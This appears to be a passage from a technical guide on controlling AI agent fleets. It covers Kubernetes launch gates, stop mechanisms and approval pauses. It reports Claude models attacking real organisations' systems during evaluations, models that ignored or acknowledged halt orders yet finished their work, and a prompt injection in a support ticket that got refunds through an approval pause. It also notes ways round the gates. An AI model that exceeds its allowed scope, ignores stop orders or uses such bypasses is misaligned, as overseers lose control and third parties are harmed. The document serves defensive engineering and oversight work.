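A default is acceptable when it only removes abilities and the harness enforces it. If the field for starting other agents is blank, the gate can enter "false" and record that the value is a default. An agent that needs sub-agents will then fail when it tries to start one, and its developer will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for starting with no access. Microsoft similarly gives new agent identities limited permissions and lets the owner or sponsor request more. But those initial permissions can include some inherited from the blueprint, so the default is only as restrictive as the blueprint.

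Other fields have no safe default, so the gate should refuse the launch when they are blank. No one employee can safely be the default owner of every agent, and the time an agent takes to stop has to be measured in a test. Even a default that looks restrictive can be dangerous. For example, if the default is to keep no state after a stop, a refund agent may restart without a record of its last request and pay a customer twice.

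### Anthropic's test environments

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) concerns tests of how well Claude models can attack computer systems. The models were supposed to work inside a simulation built by an outside company, Irregular, and attack only fictional targets. Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access. The machines were connected, and Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about it.

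In one of the tests, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers normally check for such overlaps but missed this little-known domain. It adds that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. That may have made an open connection easier to overlook.

A declaration from Anthropic with the entry "network: none" would have passed every check that reads only the document. The entry would have been present, well-formed and consistent with the prompt, but that consistency would not have been evidence that the entry was true, because both statements rested on the same mistaken assumption. The assumption affected several customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

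Watching a few trial runs would probably not have exposed the error either. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, 100 trial runs would have had less than a 1% chance of producing one. A small program that tried to open an outside web page from the test machine would probably have found the connection at once.

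Finding the incidents afterwards took far more work. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs. In September, it reported that this review had missed some runs with internet access, including one from January that involved a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further incidents as severe as the four.

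Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- block internet access by default, leaving only the connection to the model, and verify this before every evaluation
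- have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline
- state in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope
- monitor each run and end it if the model goes outside that scope.

Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and agree on it with the customer. It also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain at any time, making a true entry false even though the operator changed nothing.

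Anthropic also changed the wording of its prompts and now recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still makes sense if someone opens a connection by mistake, which would make the old wording false.

Better wording might not have been enough to prevent the incidents. In July Anthropic argued that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning alone. It had since found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of one incident, the Mythos 5 model stopped only after they gave it unambiguous evidence. Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments would have prevented all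 four incidents. These are the company's own findings, and METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

### When declarations become paperwork

An engineer with a deadline may type whatever gets the agent through the launch check. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which documents a checking tool, comes close to encouraging this by advising people whose card has missing fields to fill in every required one. The advice is sensible, but a nonsense entry could satisfy it as easily as a careful one. Google Cloud's *Quickstart* teaches users of its Agent Registry by having them register a mock agent, so an entry in the registry does not prove that a working agent exists.

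The people who review declarations can also become careless. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer.

Operators can reduce the paperwork by having software copy the model release, tool list and credentials into the declaration from the control plane, which already holds them. Google's registry fills in some fields this way, but not all. Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* warns that the registry still registers agents that don't use A2A, but can't automatically capture their address, identity or skills. Automatic registration also covers only one project, according to Google Cloud's *Register agents*, and an operator must add agents from other projects by hand. A launch gate should treat any field the software could not capture as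 blank.

Generated fields also can't show what the operator intended. In Anthropic's case, software that read the network settings might have correctly written "internet: open". The gate could have found the fault only by comparing that entry with a person's written statement that the environment should be closed. People should therefore write the purpose and intended limits themselves, while software records the actual configuration.

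A probe tests an entry by trying something, such as having a program attempt to reach a forbidden address or asking the named owner to accept responsibility before the agent starts. The Australian guidance recommends a more technical probe, in which agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Passing a probe verifies only what was tried. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped from a different test in July through a previously unknown flaw. A search for open connections might well have missed that flaw.

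Expiry makes the operator review an agent's set-up again, which can uncover many problems. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in production for problems ranging from broken tasks to misconfiguration. It required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. Like agents, training environments are numerous and change quickly, so in both cases a set-up approved months ago may no longer be sound.

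If each of the 500 refund agents needs a ten-minute review every 30 days, staff will spend about 2.8 hours a day on renewals. Identical agents could share one declaration, which cuts the work to ten minutes a month but means that any false entry applies to all 500. The shop should also send a warning well before the expiry date. Otherwise the declaration could expire while the owner is on holiday and stop the whole fleet.

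## How a launch gate checks a declaration and blocks the launch

A launch gate runs a series of checks on each request to start an agent. It first checks the declaration, then tests the environment the declaration describes. These checks can block a launch only if the software that starts agents refuses to start any agent the gate has not approved.

### From request to launch

Suppose an engineer at the refund shop wants to start agent refund-214. A full gate would work in seven steps.

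1. The engineer's deployment tool sends the gate the declaration, together with the exact program and instructions the agent will run.
2. The gate authenticates the sender, which means verifying who is asking, and confirms that this sender may start refund agents.
3. A schema check compares the declaration with a list of required fields and formats. It catches a blank owner or a date of 31 November.
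4. Policy rules compare the fields with one another and with the shop's limits. One rule might refuse any refund limit above 50 dollars.
5. Live probes test the declaration in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. A small program tries to reach the mail server, which should fail, and the payment proxy, which should succeed. Without the second attempt, a probe whose own connection was broken would report that the network block works. Another program uses a test token at the proxy, revokes it and measures how long the proxy keeps accepting it.
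6. The gate signs an approval. It computes a hash of the declaration, program and instructions, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then adds an expiry date and signs the result with a secret key.
7. The runtime, the software that actually starts the agent, verifies the signature, the hash and the date, and refuses to start anything that does not match.

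Without the last step, the gate would still catch honest mistakes, but an engineer in a hurry could bypass it by starting the agent directly. The last step prevents this only if it covers every way of starting an agent. Kubernetes, the container software used as the main example below, has a way around the gate. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, the software on each machine can run a container called a static Pod and create a copy of its record in the central system for tracking. Changing that copy does not affect the container, so someone with access to the machine could start an agent that the central gate doesn't control.

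The shop can guard against such side routes by repeating the signature check at the payment proxy. An engineer can run an unapproved agent on another computer, but the agent can't pay anyone unless the proxy fetches the payment key for it.

A signature proves that the gate approved this exact version, but the approval may have been a mistake. Anyone who holds the signing key can approve anything, so the shop has to keep the key away from the agents and the engineers who write them.

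### Kubernetes as a working gate

Kubernetes runs containers across many computers, and people and programs request changes through its central API server. An "admission controller" is code that intercepts a request after the server has authenticated the sender and confirmed their permissions, but before it stores the change. Admission controllers check requests to create, change or delete something, but not requests that only read data. Kubernetes launches containers in units called Pods, so an operator who gives each agent its own Pod can use an admission controller as a launch gate.

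The checks run in two stages. Mutating controllers run first and may edit the request, for example by filling in a default. Validating controllers then accept or reject the result without changing it, so a default owner filled in at the first stage would get past the second. A rejection at either stage ends the request.

An operator can add checks as webhooks, which are separate servers that the API server contacts over the network, or as short rules that the API server evaluates itself. The Kubernetes project recommends using rules where possible. The rule below rejects any agent without an owner or a stop method. It is written for a cluster (a group of computers under one Kubernetes system) that runs only agents.

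```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: "agent-declaration.shop.example"
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.metadata.annotations) &&
      'shop.example/owner' in object.metadata.annotations &&
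      object.metadata.annotations['shop.example/owner'] != ''
    message: "This agent has no owner."
  - expression: >-
      has(object.metadata.annotations) &&
      'shop.example/stop-method' in object.metadata.annotations &&
      object.metadata.annotations['shop.example/stop-method'] != ''
    message: "This agent has no stop method."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
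metadata:
  name: "agent-declaration-binding.shop.example"
spec:
  policyName: "agent-declaration.shop.example"
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
      - key: "kubernetes.io/metadata.name"
        operator: NotIn
        values: ["kube-system"]
```

Each expression tests whether the field exists and is not empty. The rule also covers updates, so nobody can clear the owner field after launch. An owner entry of a single space would still pass.

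The second half of the file is a binding, which applies the rule to every namespace (a named division of the cluster) except `kube-system`, where Kubernetes keeps its own components. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that a rule without a binding has no effect, so an operator could write a correct rule and see it listed in the system even though it blocks nothing.

Several other settings determine whether the gate really fails closed.

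| Setting | What it covers | Refuses the launch | Allows the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `failurePolicy` | Errors, and timeouts when a webhook does the check | Fail (the default) | Ignore |
| `validationActions` | What happens when an agent breaks the rule | Deny | Warn or Audit |
| `parameterNotFoundAction` | A missing list that the rule consults, such as approved owners | Deny, together with Fail | Allow |
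| `defaultAllow` | An outage of the server behind a separate controller that checks container images | false | true |

`failurePolicy` covers errors and misconfiguration, not rules that evaluate to false, according to Red Hat's *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]*. With the binding set to Deny, Kubernetes refuses an agent without an owner whether `failurePolicy` is Fail or Ignore. Ignore makes a difference only when the rule can't run properly. Fail isn't enough by itself to block the launch when that happens, because the API server applies `validationActions` to errors too. If an operator combines Fail with Warn, an error in the rule produces a warning and the agent starts.

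Kubernetes' sample configuration for the image-checking controller sets `defaultAllow` to true. An operator who copies it gets a check that lets everything through when its server is down.

Webhooks also need a time limit. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives a default of 10 seconds and a permitted range of 1 to 30. The API server calls mutating webhooks one after another and validating webhooks in parallel, so delays add up only in the mutating stage. If five mutating webhooks hang and are set to Ignore, a launch waits 50 seconds at the default limit before it continues. If they are set to Fail, the first timeout ends the request after 10 seconds.

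Live probes often won't finish within the 30-second limit, and a test of a stop that takes nine minutes certainly won't. The shop therefore has to run its probes before it sends the launch request. The admission check then only has to verify the signed approval, which should take milliseconds.

The Kubernetes project recommends letting mutating webhooks fail open and having a validating check examine the final state. Suppose a declaration has a field that sets whether an agent can start other agents, and a mutating webhook normally enters "false" if the field is blank. If the webhook is down, the field stays blank and the validating check refuses the launch. An engineer who filled in the field correctly can still launch during the outage.

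### How a gate can block its own recovery

A fail-closed webhook can prevent its own server from restarting. In the Kubernetes project's example, a webhook admits only Pods that carry a certain label, but the Pods that run the webhook's server lack it. When a machine running the server fails, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement Pod on another machine, but the existing webhook server rejects it. Once no copy of the server is left, the Fail setting blocks every new Pod the webhook covers, including the server's own replacement. Two webhooks that check each other's Pods can also block each other from restarting if both go down at once.

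The usual remedy is to exempt the namespace where the webhook runs from the gate. Anyone who can launch a Pod there can then bypass it, so the Kubernetes project also recommends limiting access to that namespace.

According to Kubebuilder, a toolkit for writing Kubernetes extensions, the deadlock arises only when a webhook checks built-in types such as Pods. A webhook that checks a custom record, such as an "agent" object, can't block its own server. But with that design, an engineer with permission to create Pods could start an agent without filing the custom record. A binding gate therefore has to check the Pods themselves, despite the risk of deadlock.

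A gate can also prevent agents from being stopped, because webhooks can intercept deletions as well as launches. If a webhook that intercepts every operation on Pods is set to Fail and its server becomes unreachable, Kubernetes will refuse requests to delete the agents' Pods until someone repairs or removes the webhook. The rule above avoids this by leaving out deletions. During an outage, Kubernetes updates the status of many Pods so that traffic moves to healthy machines. A webhook that checks those updates may also be overwhelmed and delay the rerouting.

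Ordinary policies are also vulnerable because they are objects in the system they protect. A user with enough privileges can delete them, and none of them apply after the API server starts until someone creates them (Kubernetes, 2026). That gap can be long after a restore from backup. Kubernetes 1.36 added an experimental way to load policies from files on the server's disk before the server accepts any requests. These policies can also block the deletion of ordinary ones. The feature is off by default, according to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*.

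With this feature, the API server does not start if a policy file is invalid, because it would otherwise run without the expected policies. If an invalid file arrives later, the server logs the error and keeps using the last good version. The cluster keeps running with its existing protection, but an operator who misses the log entry may believe that the new rule is in force.

### CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024

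CrowdStrike's validator checked each file of detection content before release, but it passed one that crashed millions of computers. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in the number of fields.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for attacks on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash takes down the whole machine. To respond quickly to new attacks, the company sends out files of detection rules without changing the software itself.

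In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a rule type whose definition file listed 21 input fields, but the code in Falcon supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked up the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The validator compared them with the definition file, which specified 21 inputs, and passed them. On customers' machines, the list held only 20 values. Falcon's code had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so it tried to read a 21st value and crashed Windows.

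Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, and many machines restarted and crashed repeatedly. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

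The company made or scheduled these changes:

- The tool that builds Falcon compares the number of fields defined with the number supplied, in use since 27 July.
- Falcon itself checks that a value exists before reading it. CrowdStrike added this on 25 July and planned to release it for existing versions by 9 August.
- The validator rejects rules that use more fields than the software supplies, due by 19 August.
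- Automated tests try a specific value in every field, not only wildcards.
- CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release. Previously, it had relied on a stress test of one sample rule for each type.
- New rules go to small groups of machines first, and customers can choose when and where to receive them.

The validator failed because it compared the rule with a document about the software instead of running the rule in the software. A launch gate has the same flaw if it checks a declaration against a list of the harness's features that nobody has compared with the harness.

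Releasing the rules in stages would probably have prevented most of the damage, since the crashes began soon after the file arrived. The policy data that triggered Google Cloud's outage in June 2025 also went everywhere at once. Changes to declarations, policy lists and shared instructions can stop a fleet of agents as quickly as changes to code can, so an operator should release them in stages too.

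The gate also needs tests with bad input. The sample declaration for refund-214 has 18 fields. Each field can be deleted, left blank or given the wrong type of value, which makes 54 declarations with one defect each. The gate should refuse all 54 and keep running, and it should accept a correct declaration.

After release, the operator needs to know whether launches are failing because the gate is refusing agents or because it has broken down, since both look the same to the engineer whose launch fails. Kubernetes counts the two separately, using different labels for requests that a webhook rejected and requests that failed because the webhook returned an error or timed out. A rise in errors and timeouts should alert whoever runs the gate, while a rise in rejections may only mean that a team has misunderstood a new field.

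### Approvals that go out of date

Kubernetes checks a Pod when someone creates or changes it, so if the shop introduces a stricter rule on Tuesday, agents that started on Monday keep running under the old one. An approval can also become outdated when someone withdraws a permission, edits the agent's instructions or gives it new work.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that misuse of an old approval can be hard to detect. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

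Checking permission before every action is the most direct remedy. For the refund fleet it means 1,000 lookups a minute. If each takes 20 milliseconds, it adds less than 0.1% to the 30 seconds between one agent's refunds. Storing the answers reduces the load, and Kubernetes' sample configuration for checking images keeps approvals for 50 seconds. In the refund fleet, an approval stored for that long would cover one further refund, so it would halve the number of lookups. After the shop withdrew permission, each agent could still issue one more refund, and the fleet could pay out up to

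$$500 \text{ agents} \times 1 \text{ refund} \times 20 \text{ dollars} = 10{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

An approval stored for an hour would cover 119 more refunds per agent and raise the maximum to about $1.2 million. The larger drawback of checking every action is that each refund now depends on the policy server.

A permission lookup would not detect an edit to the instructions. If the agents read their instructions from an ordinary database, an edit sends no request to the Kubernetes API server, so no admission check runs. The harness can use the signed approval to detect such edits. Before each task, it computes the hash of the current instructions and stops if the hash differs from the approved one. In the case of the reversed eligibility test, this check would halt the fleet before it paid any wrong refunds, unless someone had approved the faulty version. The drawback is that every correction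 to the instructions, even of a spelling mistake, needs a new approval.

When approvals expire, the gate must check agents again even if nobody has noticed a change. A shorter approval period limits how long an outdated approval lasts, but it leaves less time to repair a broken gate. With 24-hour approvals that agents renew after 12 hours, the gate can be down for 12 hours before any agent stops. With ten-minute approvals renewed after five, a 43-minute outage would stop the whole fleet. The shop should also spread out the renewals, because 500 agents launched together would otherwise all return at once. Spreading them over 12 hours would mean one renewal about every 86 seconds.

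Agents that start other agents need a further rule. A sub-agent that runs inside its parent's container creates no new Pod, so Kubernetes doesn't check it. Even declared sub-agents can multiply the shop's exposure if each receives a full copy of its parent's limits. At four refunds a minute of up to 50 dollars each, the 500 agents can pay out at most 100,000 dollars a minute. If each starts three sub-agents with the same limits, the maximum rises to 400,000 dollars a minute.

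Under inheritance of limits, a sub-agent can have only permissions that its parent has, its approval ends no later than its parent's, and the original agent and all its descendants share one allowance. The payment proxy can enforce the shared allowance by charging every refund to the original agent's allowance. Sub-agents then speed up reading claims but not paying refunds, which removes some of the benefit of running them. The Australian guidance also recommends withdrawing any extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends and prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

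The gate's own rules can also go out of date. Kubernetes describes a webhook written for an old version of its API. After the project removed that version, the webhook no longer intercepted the same kind of object created through the newer version. Nothing would have crashed, because the webhook was still running but receiving no requests. Policies loaded from disk can also differ between API servers, because each server reads its own files and nothing synchronises them. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's configuration so operators can spot differences.

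### Emergency access and old exemptions

A gate will eventually block a launch that the operator urgently needs, such as that of a corrected refund agent while the probe system is down. Kubernetes' documentation contains two designs for break-glass (emergency) access.

A webhook can have a condition that skips the check for any user with a special permission named "breakglass", which an administrator grants to particular people beforehand. But an account with every permission also has this one, so an agent running under an administrator's account could skip the gate. The API server doesn't contact the webhook about skipped requests, so the webhook's log won't show them. The operator has to record these launches in the API server's audit log and raise an alarm from there.

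In the other, used for checking images, the person who requests the launch attaches a note to the Pod, such as "break-glass" with a ticket number, and the API server forwards it to the checking server. Kubernetes does not validate these notes. If the checking server accepts them without looking up the ticket, anyone who can create a Pod can bypass the check with a made-up ticket number, including an agent that is allowed to start other agents.

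An emergency approval should expire quickly so that it doesn't become permanent. The average number of approvals open at once equals the number granted per month multiplied by how many months each lasts. An organization that grants three a month and never removes any has 36 open after a year. If each lasts 90 days, about nine are open at any time, and if each lasts one day, the average is 0.1.

Operators add many exemptions for sound engineering reasons, not in emergencies. The Kubernetes project advises them to exempt `kube-system` and the webhook's own namespace. A webhook can also have up to 64 conditions that narrow what it checks, and an operator may add one each time the gate blocks someone's work. Using Pod labels to select what a webhook checks is riskier still, because users can avoid the check by changing the label. The project therefore recommends this method only for checks that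 users opt into.

Each exemption should therefore have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, like an agent. The shop can also test for forgotten exemptions with Kubernetes' dry-run mode, in which the API server processes a request without storing the result. A script could make a dry-run request every hour, in every namespace, for a Pod without an owner. If the request succeeds, the gate is not checking that namespace, and the shop can see whether the namespace is on its list of current exemptions. The script also has to read the error message when a request fails, because the cause may be a webhook that is not marked as safe to call in dry-run mode, rather than the rule about owners.

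## What a stop order guarantees for a single agent

A launch gate is no help once refund-214 is running and paying the wrong people. The shop then has to stop the agent, and most of the ways to do that leave something running.

### Seven kinds of stop

An operator can ask the model to stop by adding an instruction to its input. The harness can pause or cancel a run, which is one execution of an agent on one task. A timeout cancels the run automatically when a time limit expires. From outside the harness, the operator can revoke the agent's credential, cut its network connection or end its process (the running program).

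The table shows what usually remains after each of these if the operator does nothing else, though details vary between products. An action is in flight when the tool has started it but it has not yet taken effect.

| Kind of stop | Action in flight | Queued job | Child agent | Live credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Completes | Runs | Runs, unless the parent passes the request on | Works |
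| Pausing | Usually completes | Waits, if the paused harness runs the queue | Often keeps running | Works |
| Cancelling | May complete after the harness reports the cancellation | Disappears only if it belongs to the cancelled run | Stops only if the harness passes the order on | Works |
| Timing out | May complete after the harness reports the timeout | As for cancelling, but an automatic retry may start | As for cancelling | Works |
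| Revoking the credential | Completes if the service has already accepted the credential | Starts, then fails at the service | Fails if it shares the credential, continues if it has its own | Stops working, sometimes after a delay |
| Cutting the network | Completes if the request has already left | Fails, and may succeed when the connection returns | Continues if it runs on another machine | Works from any other machine |
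| Ending the process | Completes if the request has already left | Survives if the queue is outside the process | Survives if it has its own process | Works |

A stop button may not stop the agent. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, documents a "stop" method that disconnects the user's screen from a run and, by default, cancels the run on the server. If a programmer has set the cancel option to false, the screen goes idle but the agent keeps working.

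Ending a process has a similar gap, because an agent's shell command can start other programs that outlive it. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes a framework that starts each command in a new process session, so that the programs the command launches form a group. On a stop order, the framework signals the whole group to exit, waits briefly, and then kills whatever is left. The developers' test starts a real child process, stops the run and confirms that the process no longer exists, rather than relying on the framework's own record, which can read "cancelled" while the program is still running.

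That method can't reach a child agent on another server. Kelly, writing for a company that sells agent controls, quotes a March 2026 post from Stanford Law's CodeX blog: "Killing the parent does not recall the children."

The shop therefore needs to combine several kinds of stop. Revoking the payment token first makes sense because the proxy then refuses new refunds from any program that still holds the token.

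### Asking the model to stop

The request is the only one of the seven that depends on the model's cooperation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models cooperate. The June study uses a one-line signal that a server includes in its ordinary output to an agent. Munirathinam compares the signal to robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay away, and describes the signal as a courtesy, not a security control.

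In the access test, an agent logged in to a server to check its free disk space and found a notice denying access to automated systems. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama-3.3-70B registered the notice in 3 of 20 trials and went ahead in all three. In an earlier, smaller test, GPT-4o was told that the server's owner had authorised the check, and it proceeded in four of five trials. That may well be the right behaviour for an authorised agent, but it means a sentence in the prompt can override the notice.

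In the mid-task test, the agent had to run several harmless commands and write a report on the server's health. After its first or second command, it received an order to halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. They never mentioned the order when it came in command output. When it came as a message, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still finished the work.

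In a repeat of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped mid-task in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. At login, Gemini had withdrawn less often than any other model except Llama, and GPT-4o-mini had withdrawn every time, so an operator can't infer one kind of compliance from the other.

The tasks were short and read-only, so some agents may have been finishing up rather than defying the order. Munirathinam also invented the signal, and the models had probably never seen it in training. Ignoring it can even be desirable, because attackers hide instructions in tool output, but a model that has learned to disregard commands there will also disregard a real stop order.

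Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to a small interceptor in the harness, which scanned each tool result for the halt signal and ended the agent's loop when it found one. With six models on a simulated task, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) and carried out 195 further actions in total. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn. The test mainly confirms that the interceptor worked with real models and did not stop any of the 60 runs without a halt signal.

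A request to the model is not a kill switch, because it depends on the agent's cooperation. A model that stopped in all 20 trials could still have a true compliance rate as low as 83%. Even if 95% of the 500 refund agents obeyed, the other 25 would keep losing 1,000 dollars a minute. The request is still worth sending, because an agent that obeys can finish tidily and report what it has done.

### The barrier contract

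Most developers build their harness on a framework, a library with ready-made functions for pausing a run, cancelling it or setting a time limit. In a July 2026 preprint, a single researcher tested whether those functions hold back actions in six widely used frameworks. The same researcher built the remedy that the preprint proposes.

The researcher argues that the functions' names and documentation imply what the preprint calls a barrier, with four clauses:

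1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. An action takes effect only once, even if the run resumes and repeats a step.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Each test, or probe, ran a fixed script in the real framework and logged when each action took effect. The probes used no language model, which removed that source of randomness, and each verdict was the same in at least three separate environments. In the table, "fails" means the probe broke the clause.

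| Situation | LangGraph | LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another action runs in parallel with an approval pause | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Has no such pause |
| The person then rejects | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Has no such pause |
| The run resumes after approval | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Not tested |
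| Cancelling while a tool blocks a separate thread | Fails | Not applicable | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cancelling a tool written as asynchronous code | Holds | Fails | Not tested | Holds | Holds | Not tested |
| A time limit expires | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds, or refuses the setting | Reports the timeout only after the action lands |

The Python versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so the probe imposed one from the surrounding program. CrewAI offers human review only after a tool has run, which is a different feature rather than a broken barrier.

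The two rows on cancelling show why the same button can work for one tool and fail for another. Python can interrupt asynchronous code at the points where it waits for something. It can't interrupt a separate thread blocked on a slow call, so the framework reports a cancellation but the action still happens later. In JavaScript, even an asynchronous tool keeps running after it is cancelled. Whether a stop order halts a refund tool may therefore depend on a programming choice that the person with the stop button can't see.

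A "holds" in the row on resuming also has limits. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, completed steps do not run again, but an interrupted step restarts from the beginning, so a refund sent early in that step could go out twice. Pausing also preserves only what the framework has saved. LangChain offers three settings for saving progress in LangGraph, and the fastest saves only when a run ends or stops for a person. Under that setting, an operator who "pauses" an agent by killing its process loses the record of what the agent had done.

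### How an action slips past an approval pause

The preprint calls its main finding the sibling leak. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above 50 dollars, and an agent can email the warehouse to issue store credit.

1. In one turn, the model requests an 80-dollar refund and an e-mail that orders 80 dollars of store credit for the same customer.
2. The framework starts both actions in the same step, on parallel branches.
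3. The refund branch reaches the approval check and suspends itself.
4. The e-mail branch has no approval check, so it continues, and the e-mail goes out.
5. The step ends. The framework reports that the run is waiting and shows the refund to a member of staff.
6. The member of staff sees that something is wrong and rejects it. The warehouse already has the e-mail.

A quicker reviewer would not have helped, because the e-mail left before the framework asked anyone.

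To find out when this happens, the researcher generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval check. All 577 actions that shared a step with the check took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the check on its own branch.

Those last 363 show that an approval check does hold back the actions behind it. The actions that leaked had no check of their own. An operator can therefore close much of the gap by putting a check on every consequential action instead of assuming that one pause covers the whole run. Running consequential actions one at a time also works, but it is slower.

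LangGraph's maintainers do not appear to have replied to the preprint, but a thread on LangChain's forum, *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, suggests that the behaviour is intentional. A user called gui asked how a safety check could immediately stop an agent running beside it. Another user, Pawel, answered from the source code that LangGraph's pause function never cancels a parallel branch. Raising an error does cancel the other branches, but only after the safety check has finished, and the agent may have acted by then. Pawel recommended running the check before the agent if no leak is acceptable.

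Public bug reports show that maintainers know of related faults. According to the preprint, LangGraph's developers have merged a partial fix for resuming after a single pause, but a request for proper handling of several simultaneous pauses remains open. The researcher found 13 public reports of stop functions failing across three projects, six about repeated actions, five about parallel pauses and two about cancellation. None of them described a parallel action going through while a person was deciding.

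### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can occur only when a model requests several actions in the same turn. The researcher wrote ten tasks, ran each 100 times per model, and counted how often the model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. The researcher then ran three of those tasks through LangGraph with four live models, 300 runs per model.

| Model | Combined the two, ten tasks | Highest rate on one task | Leaks in live runs |
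|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% | Not run |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0% | 0 of 300 |

That makes 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. Every time a model combined the actions, the consequential one took effect during the pause.

This perfect rate reveals little about the models because it results from how LangGraph schedules a step, as the preprint acknowledges. The result might also be less serious in real use. The models had combined a consequential action with lookups, but the test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If the pause had come before the consequential action, the same plans should have let only a lookup through.

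The result was weaker on more ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, an outside benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches containing a consequential action, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time.

GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. This is the more dangerous combination, because approving or rejecting one action leaves the other untouched. How often it occurs depends heavily on the task. When the researcher chose five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's reference answers, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. None of these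 numbers measures how often leaks happen in real businesses.

An attacker can make the combination much more likely. When the researcher planted a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. All 121 refunds went through during the pause, in the same kind of workflow as before.

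### Would a sturdier workflow system help?

Some companies already run long jobs on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that work can survive a crash. The researcher ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal, and it passed the one on resuming. It did not repeat an action completed before the approval pause, even after the researcher shut down the worker program and made a new one replay the whole history.

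Temporal did not hold back a parallel action during an approval pause, and it isn't documented to do so. Cancelling worked only for tools that send regular "heartbeat" messages, because Temporal delivers the cancellation through them. A tool without heartbeats completed its action after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. Actions also took effect after a timeout. Moving the refund agents to Temporal would protect against paying a refund twice when an agent resumes, but the shop would still need another way to hold back refunds during a stop.

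### A gate in front of every action

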